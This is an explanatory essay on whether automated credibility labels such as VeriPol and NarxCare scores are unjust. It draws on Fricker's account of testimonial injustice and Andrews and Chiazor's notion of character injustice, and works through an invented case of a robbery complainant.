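# Judging whether an automated credibility label is unjust: testimonial injustice and character injustice

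## What credibility labels are and which questions to ask of them

A credibility label is a mark or score that software attaches to a person or a text and that bears on how much others should believe the person. Spanish police officers have worked with such labels on robbery reports. American doctors and pharmacists see scores beside their patients' prescription histories, and researchers have built programs that search news and medical notes for wording that casts doubt on the people described. Two concepts help decide whether a label wrongs someone. In the chapter *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses that term for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker too little. Andrews and Chiazor (2024), in *Epistemic Bias as a Means for the Automated Detection of Injustices*, add character injustice, an unjustified attack on a person's character that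 leads to unfair criticism or an inaccurate picture of them.

In an invented case, a man pulls Marta's bag from her shoulder on her way home and runs. She goes to the police station, where an officer types up what she tells him. Software analyses the text and puts the label "probably false, 57%" at the top of the file. Marta has told the truth. The detective who opens the file the next morning has never met her and has forty other robberies to look into.

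Testimony is any telling, spoken or written, by which a person offers others something as true, so what Marta told the police is testimony. Some philosophers define it more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes C. A. J. Coady's definition, which requires, among other things, that the speaker have the competence or authority to state the matter truly. The broad definition works better for judging labels, because the label casts doubt on, among other things, whether Marta is in a position to state the matter truly. A hearer is anyone who receives testimony and decides how far to believe it, so the detective is a hearer even though he only reads it.

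A person's credibility on a matter is how competent and sincere a hearer takes them to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* also distinguishes these two parts. Marta is competent if she saw what happened and remembers it correctly. She is sincere if she is trying to tell the truth. A detective could doubt one without the other. He might think she is honest but too shaken to remember, or clear-headed but lying to get the insurance money. The words "probably false" could express either doubt, and a hurried reader will assume whichever comes to mind first.

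Gordon Smith (2020), in *Ethics Explainer*, contrasts two old views of how much credibility a hearer owes a stranger. David Hume thought that a hearer needs support from elsewhere, such as his own observations, before he is justified in believing what people tell him. Immanuel Kant thought that people owe one another a presumption of belief, as a mark of respect. Philosophers still divide along roughly this line, and a label like Marta's plays a different role on each view. If the detective may believe her unless he has a reason for doubt, the label is supposed to be that reason. If he needs positive grounds for believing her, he has few to begin with, and the label seems to take some of them away. Either way, he has to know how good the label is as evidence. According to Fricker, a hearer must match the credibility he gives a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth.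 Giving less than the evidence about the speaker supports is a credibility deficit, and giving more is a credibility excess.

### Three kinds of tool

Credibility tools differ in what input they use and whom they label. Some judge what a person says. VeriPol, which Spain's National Police used until October 2024, estimated from the text of a robbery report how likely the report was to be false. *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018) describes the system. Officers wrote the reports, so the software analysed a police officer's version of the complainant's story rather than the complainant's own words, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025).

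Other tools ignore what a person has said and score the person from records. NarxCare, for example, turns a patient's history of controlled-drug prescriptions into three-digit scores. More than 20 US states use it, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*. The scores count as credibility labels because they are on the screen when the patient explains that she is in pain and needs a controlled drug.

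Tools can also flag what others have written about a person. Andrews and Chiazor built one for headlines, and *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* searched more than 13 million medical notes for words that undermine patients' credibility. These flags mark the journalist's or doctor's wording and are meant to help the person described, so mistakes affect different people than VeriPol's did. When VeriPol wrongly flagged a report, an honest complainant came under suspicion. When a headline tool wrongly flags a word, the journalist has a grievance, and when it misses an unfair word, the person in the headline is still described unfairly.

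### From text to label

In the simplest method, someone lists the words that count and a program searches for them. Anyone can inspect the list, which is an advantage, but the results depend heavily on which words it includes. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* found credibility-undermining language in fewer than 1% of notes. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* found language of doubt in most of the 54,936 hospital admission notes it covered. The notes came from different settings, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of words. The admission-note study counted terms such as "denies" and "complains", which doctors have used to describe symptoms for nearly 200 years. A doctor who writes that a patient "denies chest pain" may mean only that the patient reported none. Andrews and Chiazor also point out that people must keep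 auditing and updating word lists as new forms of slanted wording appear. Their own tool consults its lists only after a trained program has picked out a suspect word.

That trained program is a classifier, which sorts texts or people into categories using patterns learned from labelled examples. The labels on those examples are called training labels. For VeriPol, they came from an officer with long experience of interrogation, who spent two years reviewing robbery reports and marking them true or false. The developers dropped many reports that were too uncertain to call, leaving 534 true reports and 588 false ones. If the officer had a mistaken idea of what a liar sounds like, the classifier had no independent information to correct it.

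The classifier uses the examples to learn a weight for each feature of the text, such as the presence of a given word. VeriPol used logistic regression, which adds the weighted features and a constant to get a total z, then converts z into a probability of falsehood with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A positive weight raises this probability and a negative weight lowers it. The word translated as "day" had a weight of 0.4825. Suppose that Marta's statement without that word has z = −0.20, a probability of 45%. If she happens to use the word and nothing else changes, z rises to 0.28 and the probability to 57%.

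Those twelve points matter because of the threshold, the score at which the label changes. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues set it at 0.5 when they tested VeriPol. At that setting, Marta's file is unremarkable at 45% and "probably false" at 57%. People have thresholds too. Fricker notes that prejudice rarely makes a hearer reject something manifestly believable. More often it slightly lowers the speaker's credibility, sometimes enough to put her below the point at which the hearer believes her.

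A false positive is a case that the software flags even though it lacks the property the flag stands for, and a false negative is a case that has the property but isn't flagged. These terms are easy to mix up in lie detection, where "positive" means that the software found a lie. Marta, an honest complainant whose report is labelled "probably false", is a false positive, and a liar whose report passes as true is a false negative. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% would clear Marta, but also a liar whose report scored 55%. Unless the scores separate honest people from liars perfectly, whoever sets the threshold chooses which kind of mistake to make more often.

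Both errors turn up in *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), an audit of French headlines that used classifiers to detect slanted presentation. One classifier flagged a headline asking what people die from across the world, apparently because it was a question, although the article was plainly about epidemiology. Another missed a headline about Travellers assaulting a mayor. Its training examples contained too few headlines about Travellers, so it tended to overlook wording that set them apart as a group. The missed headline is more worrying than the flagged question, which looks like a harmless slip, because that kind of miss will keep affecting the same people.

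Large language models, general-purpose programs trained on very large amounts of text, now do much of this sorting for news. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from four independently developed families on Chinese headlines and found that a headline's framing shifted the models' judgments of how misleading and how serious a story was. A slanted headline could therefore also harm its subject by affecting the software meant to assess it.

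### Five questions, in order

Marta's label is wrong, but it does not follow that it is unjust. Fricker leaves room for innocent error: a hearer who underrates a speaker through an honest mistake, or even through a careless one, does her no testimonial injustice if no prejudice is at work. If the word "day" tipped Marta over the threshold, and the word has nothing to do with who she is, she may simply have been unlucky. (She can still complain about a police force that relies on such software.)

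A stereotype, meaning a widely held association between a social group and an attribute, can be accurate and still cause harm. Smith (2025), in *Accurate Stereotypes and Testimonial Injustice*, discusses an example from the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot. In a society that has kept women out of science, women are less likely than men to have scientific expertise. Colleagues who rely on that generalisation will still underrate a woman who does have the expertise. In the same way, a risk score could be wrong about the patient at the counter even if it is accurate for most people with the same kind of record.

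So an error rate alone is not enough to determine whether a label is unjust. Someone judging a label can work through five questions in order, since the later ones are hard to answer without the earlier ones.

1. What does the label mean, taken as a statement about this person? It may concern her sincerity, her competence, her character in general or none of these. A Narcotic Narx Score of 504, as Bamboo Health explains it, means that a patient has four active narcotic prescriptions (the last digit) and a certain rank for past exposure compared with other patients in the state's records (the first two). Honesty does not come into it. A pharmacist who takes the number as a sign of lying has added that himself.

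2. Is the credibility it leaves her lower than the evidence supports? This takes some arithmetic, about how often the label is wrong and how common the thing it flags is to begin with. It also takes a look behind the number. Bamboo Health acknowledges that several different prescription patterns can produce the same Narx Score, and that only the underlying record shows which pattern a patient has. The evidence must be the evidence about her, including whatever the software never received.

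3. Does a stereotype explain the shortfall? One could enter through the training labels, the word weights or the records. Among the VeriPol weights that Civio lists is one for the word "Chinese", which counted towards a report being true. That is a reason to look further. The weight by itself does not reveal whether the word described victims, robbers or shops, or whether anyone's beliefs about Chinese people had anything to do with it.

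4. Does identity change the label? For a text, the direct check is a swap test: run the same text twice, changing only the signs of the author's or subject's identity, and compare the results. Leaving identity out of the inputs is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Bamboo Health states that NarxCare's analytics do not include race or ethnicity, but prescription records are the product of earlier decisions by doctors, who could usually see the patient.

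5. What do its readers do with it? The detective might treat "probably false" as a reason to ring Marta and ask two more questions, or he might close the file. Bamboo Health tells prescribers and pharmacists that nothing in NarxCare should be the sole justification for refusing a drug. Whether they keep to that is a fact about prescribers and pharmacists, and testing the software cannot establish it.

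## Fricker's account of testimonial injustice

If the detective believes Marta less than the evidence supports, whether he has done her an injustice depends on why. Fricker works out which reasons make it an injustice in the first two chapters of her book *Epistemic Injustice*. She relies heavily on examples, and the two most important come from fiction.

In Anthony Minghella's screenplay for *The Talented Mr Ripley*, set in the 1950s, Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared. His fiancée, Marge Sherwood, rightly suspects that his supposed friend Tom Ripley has murdered him. Ripley has Dickie's rings, which Dickie told her he would never take off. Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, is desperate to know what has happened, but he brushes her aside: "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He may well mean it kindly, since he thinks she is overwrought. Fricker still describes the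 remark as an exercise of identity power, a capacity to control what other people do that depends on shared ideas of what it means to be, for example, a woman or a man. Nobody in the conversation has to believe those ideas. Marge could know that the stereotype of the irrational woman is false and still be silenced by it.

The other example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young black man in Alabama in 1935, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Tom's left arm has been useless since a boyhood accident. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker thinks it crucial that the jurors really believe he is guilty. If they had privately believed Tom and convicted him out of spite, they would have wronged him terribly, but not by disbelieving him.

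The jurors think that Tom is lying, as Crawford (2021) points out in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, so they doubt his sincerity. Greenleaf, by contrast, accepts that Marge means what she says but doubts that she is capable of judging the matter.

Both cases fit Fricker's general definition of testimonial injustice as a prejudicial credibility deficit. The prejudice has to cause the deficit. Suppose Marge had lied to Greenleaf about Dickie several times and he doubted her only for that reason. He might still have the same low opinion of women, but it would not explain his doubt.

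### Mistakes without prejudice

Fricker uses an example to show why honest and careless mistakes fall outside her definition. A philosopher who specialises in ethics talks to an academic whom she has looked up online. He was listed under medical sciences, so she takes him for a medic, and when he attacks a theory in her field she gives his opinion less weight than she would give a fellow ethicist's. He is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department, so he suffers a credibility deficit, but only through bad luck. If she had got his profession wrong through a hopelessly careless web search, she would be to blame for her carelessness, but she still wouldn't have insulted him as someone who knows things. Fricker admits that excluding such cases is partly a decision about how to use a word, and that others could call innocent errors a weak form of testimonial injustice. She keeps the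 term for cases where something in the hearer's judgement is ethically bad.

Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, discusses a harder example from Fricker's second chapter. A speaker avoids the hearer's eye and keeps pausing mid-sentence, as if he were making up his story, and the hearer decides that he is lying. Fricker stipulates that the rule behind this judgement is reliable and free of prejudice, but this speaker is telling the truth and is just very shy. She compares him with an honest used-car salesman, and with a habitual liar who shouts, truthfully, that the house is on fire. Nobody wrongs the liar by ignoring him. Fricker sees no morally important difference between his case and the shy man's, so she concludes that the shy man has had bad luck and that his hearer has not wronged him either. She thinks injustices would be too easy to commit if mistakes like this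 counted as injustices.

Suppose Marta's detective relied on a credibility label from software that was right about most reports worded like hers. He would be in much the same position as the shy man's hearer, and by Fricker's reasoning he would have done Marta no testimonial injustice.

### What makes a stereotype prejudicial

Hearers have to decide quickly whether to trust people they hardly know, and Fricker accepts that they need stereotypes to do it. She therefore has to separate prejudicial stereotypes from ordinary generalisations. She borrows an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in an isolated community and believes that women are not capable of abstract thought. He has never met a woman who is much of an abstract thinker, and the books in the local library are by men, so he may be making an honest mistake. But when he still believes this after studying alongside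 very able women at university, his belief looks like prejudice.

A negative identity-prejudicial stereotype, as Fricker defines it, involves a disparaging association between a group and an attribute such as dishonesty. The association need not be a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fricker's example of a feminist who believes in equality between the sexes but still reacts badly to women who run for office.

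The association must also resist counter-evidence. This condition concerns how the hearer holds the stereotype, so even a true stereotype can be prejudicial, Maitra notes, if the hearer would have kept it had the evidence been different. Fricker adds that the resistance is "typically" the hearer's fault as a thinker, which allows for exceptions such as Greenleaf. She does not blame him for his resistance, although she thinks he does Marge an injustice.

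Finally, the resistance must come from what Fricker calls an "ethically bad affective investment". The hearer clings to the stereotype because of a feeling about the group, such as hatred or contempt. Fricker treats some other feelings as ethically neutral, such as loyalty to one's own group or a sense that change is threatening. Crawford doubts this distinction, because loyalty and fear of change seem central to many plainly racist motives. She seems right, and if so, more hearers are prejudiced than Fricker's definition covers. Software has no feelings, so whether it can be prejudiced in this sense is a separate question.

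### Incidental, systematic and persistent injustice

Some prejudices have nothing to do with social groups. Fricker imagines a science journal whose referees are dogmatically prejudiced against a certain research method, so they give too little credibility to anyone who uses it. These researchers suffer a genuine testimonial injustice, but Fricker calls it incidental because the prejudice does not affect them outside the journal, for example by making them more likely to lose a court case or a flat.

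The racial prejudice that makes the jury disbelieve Tom Robinson affects every part of his life, and it also exposes him to economic, political and legal injustices that have nothing to do with testimony. Fricker calls a testimonial injustice systematic when a shared prejudice connects it to other injustices like these. Systematic testimonial injustice is her central case because she wants to understand how disbelief fits into broader social injustice. The prejudices that affect every part of a person's life are mainly, and perhaps only, identity prejudices, so in the central case testimonial injustice is an identity-prejudicial credibility deficit.

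Fricker notes an exception in which research scientists at a large conference dismiss the few philosophers of science present as out of touch. The scientists are prejudiced against a social identity of a sort, but this prejudice matters only at the conference, so the injustice is incidental.

Incidental injustices can still be severe. The journal's referees could ruin an author's life by repeatedly rejecting her work if her career depended on them. Fricker calls an injustice persistent when it recurs over time, and the worst cases, like Tom's, are both persistent and systematic. Suppose the detective doubted Marta because she was an immigrant, and she had already lost a job because of the same prejudice. The injustice would be systematic even if she never went to the police again. If she reported four more robberies and the police disbelieved her each time for the same reason, it would also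 be persistent.

### Informants and sources of information

According to Fricker, the primary harm in every testimonial injustice, whatever else follows, is that the hearer wrongs the speaker as a giver of knowledge. Fricker explains this harm by distinguishing informants, who tell people things and can take part in giving and asking for reasons, from sources of information, which are anything from which someone can glean a fact. The distinction draws on Edward Craig's story, which *Varieties of testimonial injustice* retells, about a simple community whose members need true beliefs and look for others who can supply them.

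One person can be both an informant and a source of information. If the detective notices a bruise on Marta's shoulder and infers that someone pulled hard on her bag, he uses her as a source of information without wronging her. Fricker objects only when a hearer undermines someone's general status as a knower and so treats her as a *mere* source. She holds that a hearer with a significant identity prejudice against the speaker always does this. A program that scans a statement for verbal signs of lying also uses the speaker as a source, much as a doctor does when listening to a patient's speech for signs of a stroke. That alone is not an injustice by Fricker's standard.

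Fricker considers the primary harm serious because she thinks the capacity to give knowledge is essential to human value. A hearer who denies that capacity also symbolically degrades the speaker as a human being. Other harms may follow, depending on the circumstances. Tom is imprisoned, and guards shoot him dead, reportedly as he tries to escape. An employee may miss a promotion because her managers think she lacks judgement. People who are repeatedly disbelieved can also lose confidence in their own minds, give up true beliefs and stop defending their views. Marge becomes hysterical and starts to contradict herself as Greenleaf and others keep dismissing her, and her behaviour then seems to prove them right. Hearers can be harmed too, as Greenleaf is when he dismisses Marge even though she knows the truth he badly wants about his son.

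### Can too much credibility be an injustice?

Prejudice can raise credibility as well as lower it, as when a hearer trusts someone because of an upper-class accent. Fricker denies that a single case of excess credibility does the speaker a testimonial injustice. She admits that it can be unwelcome. An overworked family doctor may have patients who think he knows more than he does, and a professor may get useless comments on a draft because her junior colleague admires her too much to criticise it. But nobody has insulted either of them as a knower, since their hearers think too highly of them.

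Fricker also denies that credibility excess is unjust because someone has taken more than a fair share. Wealth has to be divided because it can run short, but she argues that credibility is not generally finite, so the hearer only has to match it to the evidence. She makes one concession, for a member of a ruling elite whom everyone has flattered since childhood until he is too arrogant to learn anything. She thinks he has probably suffered a testimonial injustice, but only through the accumulation of many excesses, none of which wronged him enough to count as one by itself.

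*Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) disputes the claim about finitude and argues that both deficits and excesses can wrong people. Fricker's own example supports this, since she calls Tom's trial "a zero-sum contest" between his word and Mayella's. If she says that he attacked her and he denies it, a juror who is 90% sure of her account can be at most 10% sure of his. Any undeserved credibility that Mayella receives therefore reduces Tom's. Luzzi attributes to the philosopher José Medina cases in which an excess for one social group brings a deficit for another. Fricker could accept all this and still say that the injustice to Tom lies in his own deficit.

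Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, argues instead that the person the hearer overrates can be the victim. In one of her examples, a man in a shop asks another shopper where to find dryer sheets. She says she doesn't know and doesn't work there. He replies that he knows she doesn't work there, but she is a woman. In another, some American students stuck on an algebra problem ask an Asian-American student at a nearby table, because they have heard that Asian-Americans are good at maths.

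The hearers in these examples treat the speaker as interchangeable with anyone else of her type. Davis calls the resulting harm compulsory representation: people welcome the speaker's contribution only when they want something they think her group knows. For example, when a seminar discusses an article about black men, the professor may ask a black woman for "your experience", though he would have been just as satisfied to hear from any other black student. Davis adds that the pressure of speaking for a whole group can make someone too anxious to share what she does know.

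Crawford doubts that treating people as interchangeable is enough to wrong them. Someone who wants to understand sexism on a military base might give extra weight to what a servicewoman says because she is a woman, without caring which servicewoman he hears from. He may be naive, but it isn't clear that he wrongs her. Davis's argument is stronger when the speaker has little choice or when people ignore her on every other subject, as in the seminar. The dryer-sheet example also seems to contain an ordinary credibility deficit, because the shopper says she doesn't know and the man won't accept it. The dispute matters for labels because it bears on whether a person has any complaint of her own when a tool overrates her because of a flattering stereotype. Fricker would say that a single label of this kind does her no testimonial injustice.

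### What a hearer owes a speaker

Maitra argues that Fricker's account is too broad in one respect and too narrow in others. In one of Maitra's examples, Zara has too much news to read, so she deletes an article as soon as its author calls himself a committed supporter of the tea party, a right-wing American political movement. She knows little about the movement, distrusts its supporters and never reads anything that might change her mind. The author is in fact reliable on his subject. On Maitra's reading of Fricker's definition, Zara commits a testimonial injustice, but intuitively she does not wrong him, because she never owed him a fair hearing.

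Fricker could answer that Zara's political dislike is not an ethically bad feeling, so the case doesn't meet her definition. That answer works less well for another of Maitra's examples. A commuter has negative associations with strong Southern accents, and because of them she dismisses the opinions of a stranger in the next seat. Maitra thinks the commuter does the stranger no injustice either.

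Maitra suggests that a credibility deficit is an injustice only when the hearer has an obligation to get the speaker's credibility right. Jurors take on that obligation with their role, and Greenleaf may have it because Marge is almost family. This obligation might also depend on how much the speaker has at stake. Maitra answers the objection that Zara does commit an injustice, though a small one, by saying that someone would still have to explain what makes it small, and that Fricker herself doesn't want injustices to be so easy to commit. Her proposal also explains why jurors would wrong Tom if they stopped listening to him out of laziness. Marta's detective clearly has the obligation, since weighing such reports is his job and she has a lot to lose. A stranger who sees her label on a screen and thinks no more about it may owe her much less.

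Maitra also returns to the shy speaker, and her objection here is central to the problem with labels. She compares two cases. If a man with a shifty manner is explaining to a neighbour why he missed lunch, it hardly matters that she disbelieves him. But if a rape victim with the same manner reports the crime to a police officer, and he dismisses her on that basis without trying to check her story, he seems to wrong her even if the rule about shifty people is perfectly reliable. Whether he commits an injustice depends partly on what else he could have done to find out the truth. This is more convincing than Fricker's blanket exclusion, because a rule that is right nine times out of ten gives the officer a reason to doubt her but doesn't excuse him from making basic checks.

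In another of Maitra's examples, Arthur, a black man in a segregated society, applies for a job in accounting. The schools for black children are so bad that few black adults have the necessary skills, but Arthur has taught himself. Simon, the white employer, relies on this accurate generalisation and doesn't believe Arthur when he says he has the skills. Arthur suffers the same kinds of harm as the victims in Fricker's examples, and he is likely to suffer them wherever he looks for work. Maitra treats this as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to say that he suffers a testimonial injustice.

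Maitra's last objection is to Fricker's definition of prejudice. In one example, David concludes that black people are lazy after seeing a few unemployed black neighbours in his building. He would change his mind if he met the many others nearby who don't fit the stereotype, but he avoids them because he dislikes black people. He doesn't resist counter-evidence, because his avoidance ensures that he never gets any. In another example, Paul generalises to all women from the handful he has known. Maitra thinks that both men are prejudiced if dislike or disrespect explains their poor handling of the evidence. Otherwise, a hearer whose contempt kept him from looking for counter-evidence could escape the charge of injustice.

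### Prejudice against what someone says

Fricker concentrates on prejudice against speakers, while Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, discusses prejudice against what speakers say. In *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, Dorian tells Lord Henry that the actress he loves is a genius, and Lord Henry replies that no woman is a genius. Lord Henry has nothing against Dorian as a speaker, but he finds the claim absurd because he is prejudiced against women. Davis (2021), in *A Tale of Two Injustices*, treats identity-based and content-based testimonial injustice as two varieties of the same injustice. According to Lowe, the philosophers Robin Dembroff and Dennis Whitcomb classify the content-based variety under the broader heading of epistemic injustice.

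Lowe starts from the idea that a hearer weighs how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the statement would be whoever made it. Prejudice can distort either judgment. He then reinterprets Tom Robinson's trial. Mayella testifies that she offered Tom a nickel to break up an old piece of furniture. Tom says that he did such jobs for nothing because he felt sorry for her. In Fricker's reading, that answer destroys what little trust the jurors had in him. Lowe thinks that it makes the story itself incredible to them, because they cannot imagine a black man pitying a white woman. Even a juror with no prejudice about black people's honesty could reject Tom's story because he believed that black men don't behave like that.

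Fricker's remedy is for hearers to notice their prejudices against speakers and correct for them. Lowe argues that hearers also have to criticise the ideology that produces both these prejudices and prejudices about how a group behaves. People who accept such an ideology have to explain away the group's denials, so it tends to portray the group as dishonest too. Lowe gives no figure for how often both prejudices occur in the same case, which is an empirical question. He accepts that testimonial injustice is very common on his view, but many instances are trivial, such as when a hearer gives a statement a credence of 0.6 when it deserved 0.65.

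A police force could therefore hide complainants' names and accents from its detectives and still treat some complainants unjustly. Suppose Marta described the thief as a white man in a good suit, and the detective thought such men don't snatch bags. He could disbelieve her without being prejudiced against her.

### Whether the hearer could justify it to the speaker

Crawford accepts that prejudiced disbelief wrongs the speaker but rejects Fricker's explanation of how. Greenleaf doesn't seem to deny that Marge is a knower. The stereotype that makes him doubt that she can judge calmly might also lead him to trust her completely about a friend's feelings. Davis reports a related argument from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus. A thermometer can mislead people, but nobody accuses it of insincerity, so calling someone a liar, however unfairly, treats her as a person with a mind.

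Crawford's alternative applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to belief. On this moral theory, an act is wrong if people looking for rules that everyone could accept would have good reason to reject any principle that allowed it. Crawford compares a principle that permits hearers to give women too little credibility because of a stereotype with one that prohibits it. Marge's reason to reject the first comes from Fricker's own book. When others take someone's word seriously, she has to check what she thinks and settle on what she can defend, and so develops a stable sense of who she is. A hearer who dismisses her in advance shuts her out of this process. Greenleaf's reason to reject the second is that correcting a deep-rooted habit of mind is tiring. Crawford judges his reason much weaker, and concludes that he wrongs Marge by responding to her in a way he could not justify.

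Crawford's approach solves a difficulty in Fricker's account. Fricker holds that the primary harm is present in every case, yet concedes that it would be melodramatic to say that one dismissal stunts a person's identity. Crawford compares general principles, so she can count what would happen to women if hearers everywhere followed a principle permitting such dismissals, even when Greenleaf's remark alone does little damage. She extends the argument to excess credibility. The Asian-American student also has an interest in being told when his reasons are bad, and he loses that correction if others accept his answers because of his race.

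The drawback is that her test gives no quick answers, because someone has to compare the burdens in each kind of case. Crawford allows that mental shortcuts may sometimes be justified, which could explain why Zara may skip an article when there are hundreds more to read, without Maitra's appeal to special relationships. The test also makes the effort of checking relevant to Marta's complaint. The detective would struggle to defend a principle that spared him a phone call, though he might be able to defend one that spared him a week's investigation of every doubtful robbery report.

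## Character injustice and how it differs from testimonial injustice

Testimonial injustice requires a speaker and a hearer who judges how far to believe them. But credibility labels can also be attached to people who have given no testimony. Readers can form a bad opinion of a duchess from a headline about her clothes, or of a patient who is still unconscious from a warning on the patient's record. Andrews and Chiazor coined the term "character injustice" in 2024 because they wanted their text-analysis program to detect wrongs of this kind in the news. They define it as an unjustified attack on a person's character that results in unfair criticism or an inaccurate picture of them, and give exaggeration and defamation as examples.

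The term "character injustice" doesn't seem to be widely used, and no philosopher seems to have criticised it. Researchers who want to measure epistemic injustice already have many older categories to use. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026), for instance, covers epistemic objectification, which means treating a knower as a mere source or object of information. The definition of character injustice has therefore had little testing, and some of its words need to be defined more precisely.

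### What the definition requires

An attack can be a single adjective. One of Andrews and Chiazor's headlines reports that Meghan Markle, the Duchess of Sussex, spent a "staggering" £38,000 on clothes for a charity trip. The figure may be correct, but calling it "staggering" presents her as extravagant. The writer need not have intended any harm, since Andrews and Chiazor designed their program mainly for journalists who use biased words unintentionally.

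They don't define character. In ordinary use it covers moral traits such as honesty, greed and vanity. Telling the detective that Marta has poor eyesight gives a reason to doubt what she saw but doesn't attack her character. So sincerity, one of the two parts of credibility, belongs to character, while competence, the other, mostly does not, although a word like "hysterical" falls in between.

The definition also requires the attack to have a result, which makes it slightly circular, because anyone who attacks a person's character without justification has already criticised her unfairly. The requirement of unfair criticism adds something only if it refers to what other people then think or say about her. An inaccurate picture of her is easier to establish, because someone can compare it with what she is actually like. The definition depends most on the word "unjustified", which Andrews and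 Chiazor explain least.

### Framing injustice

Andrews and Chiazor's program also checks for framing injustice, in which a writer harms the person described by using negative, one-sided wording when neutral wording was available. To pick out suspect words, they adapted a program from *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019), a study of how Wikipedia editors correct slanted sentences. One of the study's examples of framing is "pilfered from" in place of "based on".

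"Pilfered" is a framing word that also accuses someone of theft. The two injustices often overlap like this, because framing concerns how the writer puts something and character concerns what the writer attacks. But either can occur without the other. A reporter who writes that a candidate "scraped" 52% of the vote slants the story against her without attacking her character. A reporter who writes in neutral language that Marta has a conviction for fraud does attack her character, and if Marta has no such conviction, the attack is a character injustice.

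Writers can also slant a story by choosing what to include. *NeuS* (2022), a study of neutral news summaries, calls this informational framing and finds that it mostly consists of extra information that changes the overall impression. Andrews and Chiazor define framing injustice by wording alone, so it would not cover a calmly worded but irrelevant mention of an old arrest, though character injustice might.

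The January 2026 revision of Andrews and Chiazor's paper includes a survey in which 22 journalists, editors, teachers and other writers labelled 16 headlines, half about Meghan and half about Kate Middleton, now the Princess of Wales. "Character injustice" was the most common answer for 11 headlines, including all eight about Meghan, and "none" was the most common for four. The paper gives identical answers for the headline about Meghan's clothes and one about a dress of Kate's, so one of the 11 may be a copying mistake. On the remaining headline, about Kate and her husband "secretly" setting up companies, framing and character tied with seven votes each. Either answer is reasonable, since the writer used a slanted word to make the couple look sly. Testimonial injustice was not the most common answer for any headline, as one would expect, since few of them report anything the women said.

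### The writer's words and the hearer's judgement

Fricker locates testimonial injustice in a hearer's judgement of a speaker. Andrews and Chiazor cite Fricker, but they describe it as occurring when word choices modify how believable a statement seems, because of prejudice about the person who made it. Their description closely resembles the definition of "epistemological bias" in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, which is about language that subtly changes the believability of a proposition. Andrews and Chiazor's version suits a program that has only words as input, but it changes which cases count as testimonial injustice.

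Suppose a prejudiced reporter writes that Marta "claims" a man took her bag, when he would have written "said" for a bank manager. Even if every reader ignores the verb and believes her, this is an injustice in Andrews and Chiazor's sense. On Fricker's account the readers have done nothing wrong, although the reporter may have. Now suppose he writes "said" and a prejudiced reader disbelieves Marta anyway. That is a testimonial injustice on Fricker's account, but a program would not flag the sentence.

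A slanted word is therefore evidence, though not proof, of how the writer judged the speaker, and it may cause readers to judge her the same way. *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records* (2023), which counts suspect terms in patients' notes, concedes that a term on its list may not cast doubt on the patient "as a sayer". Andrews and Chiazor's term "modified" also covers words that make a statement more believable, while Fricker denies that a single case of excess credibility is a testimonial injustice.

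The difference matters most when the person described has said nothing. Fricker's account can still cover some of these cases. McWilliams explains in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that a testimonial injustice can be pre-emptive, when prejudice stops anyone from asking for a person's testimony. Prejudice might have stopped a newspaper from asking Meghan for comment, for example. But even if the newspaper had asked her, believed her and printed her reply, the word "staggering" would still have made her look extravagant.

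*To Kill a Mockingbird* contains a similar case. The children swap frightening stories about Boo Radley, a recluse. He says nothing in his own defence, so nobody can disbelieve him, but the stories give the children a false picture of him. When the young narrator asks a neighbour, Miss Maudie, whether the stories are true, she defends Boo's character but blames the stories mostly on "coloured folks", disparaging a whole group as gossips. Fricker quotes this remark as an example of the almost cosy stereotypes that help to sustain crueller ones.

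With a label, the two injustices can therefore happen at different times. If someone puts an unfounded "drug-seeking" warning on an unconscious patient's record, they have already attacked her character. She suffers a testimonial injustice only if she wakes up, says she is in pain, and a nurse disbelieves her out of prejudice, or if prejudice stops the staff from asking her. An auditor could find the attack on her character by comparing the record with the facts, but would have to find out what the staff did to identify a testimonial injustice.

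### Four versions of Marta's case

The detective likes Marta and is sure she is honest. But he assumes that women of her age get flustered, so he gives little weight to her description of the thief, whom she saw clearly. This is testimonial injustice alone, because he gives her a prejudiced credibility deficit without attacking her character.

Character injustice can occur without testimonial injustice. A neighbour falsely claims online that Marta leaves her small children alone at night, and people who read the post think less of her. They still believe that a man took her bag, and so does the detective.

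Character injustice and testimonial injustice can occur together. Suppose the officer who types up Marta's statement adds that she is the type who invents robberies for the insurance. His only reason is that she is an immigrant. The detective shares his prejudice, so he finds the note convincing and disbelieves her. If the detective had no such prejudice and simply trusted a colleague, his own mistake might be innocent on Fricker's account, but the officer would still have wronged Marta in both ways. A detective who trusts a biased label could be in the same position.

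In this version, Marta suffers neither injustice. She has admitted inventing two earlier robberies, and the officer records this accurately. The detective gives her story little weight until he has checked the street cameras. She is telling the truth this time, and the note counts against both her honesty and her story. But the note is accurate and relevant, and the detective has made the basic checks that Maitra's argument requires.

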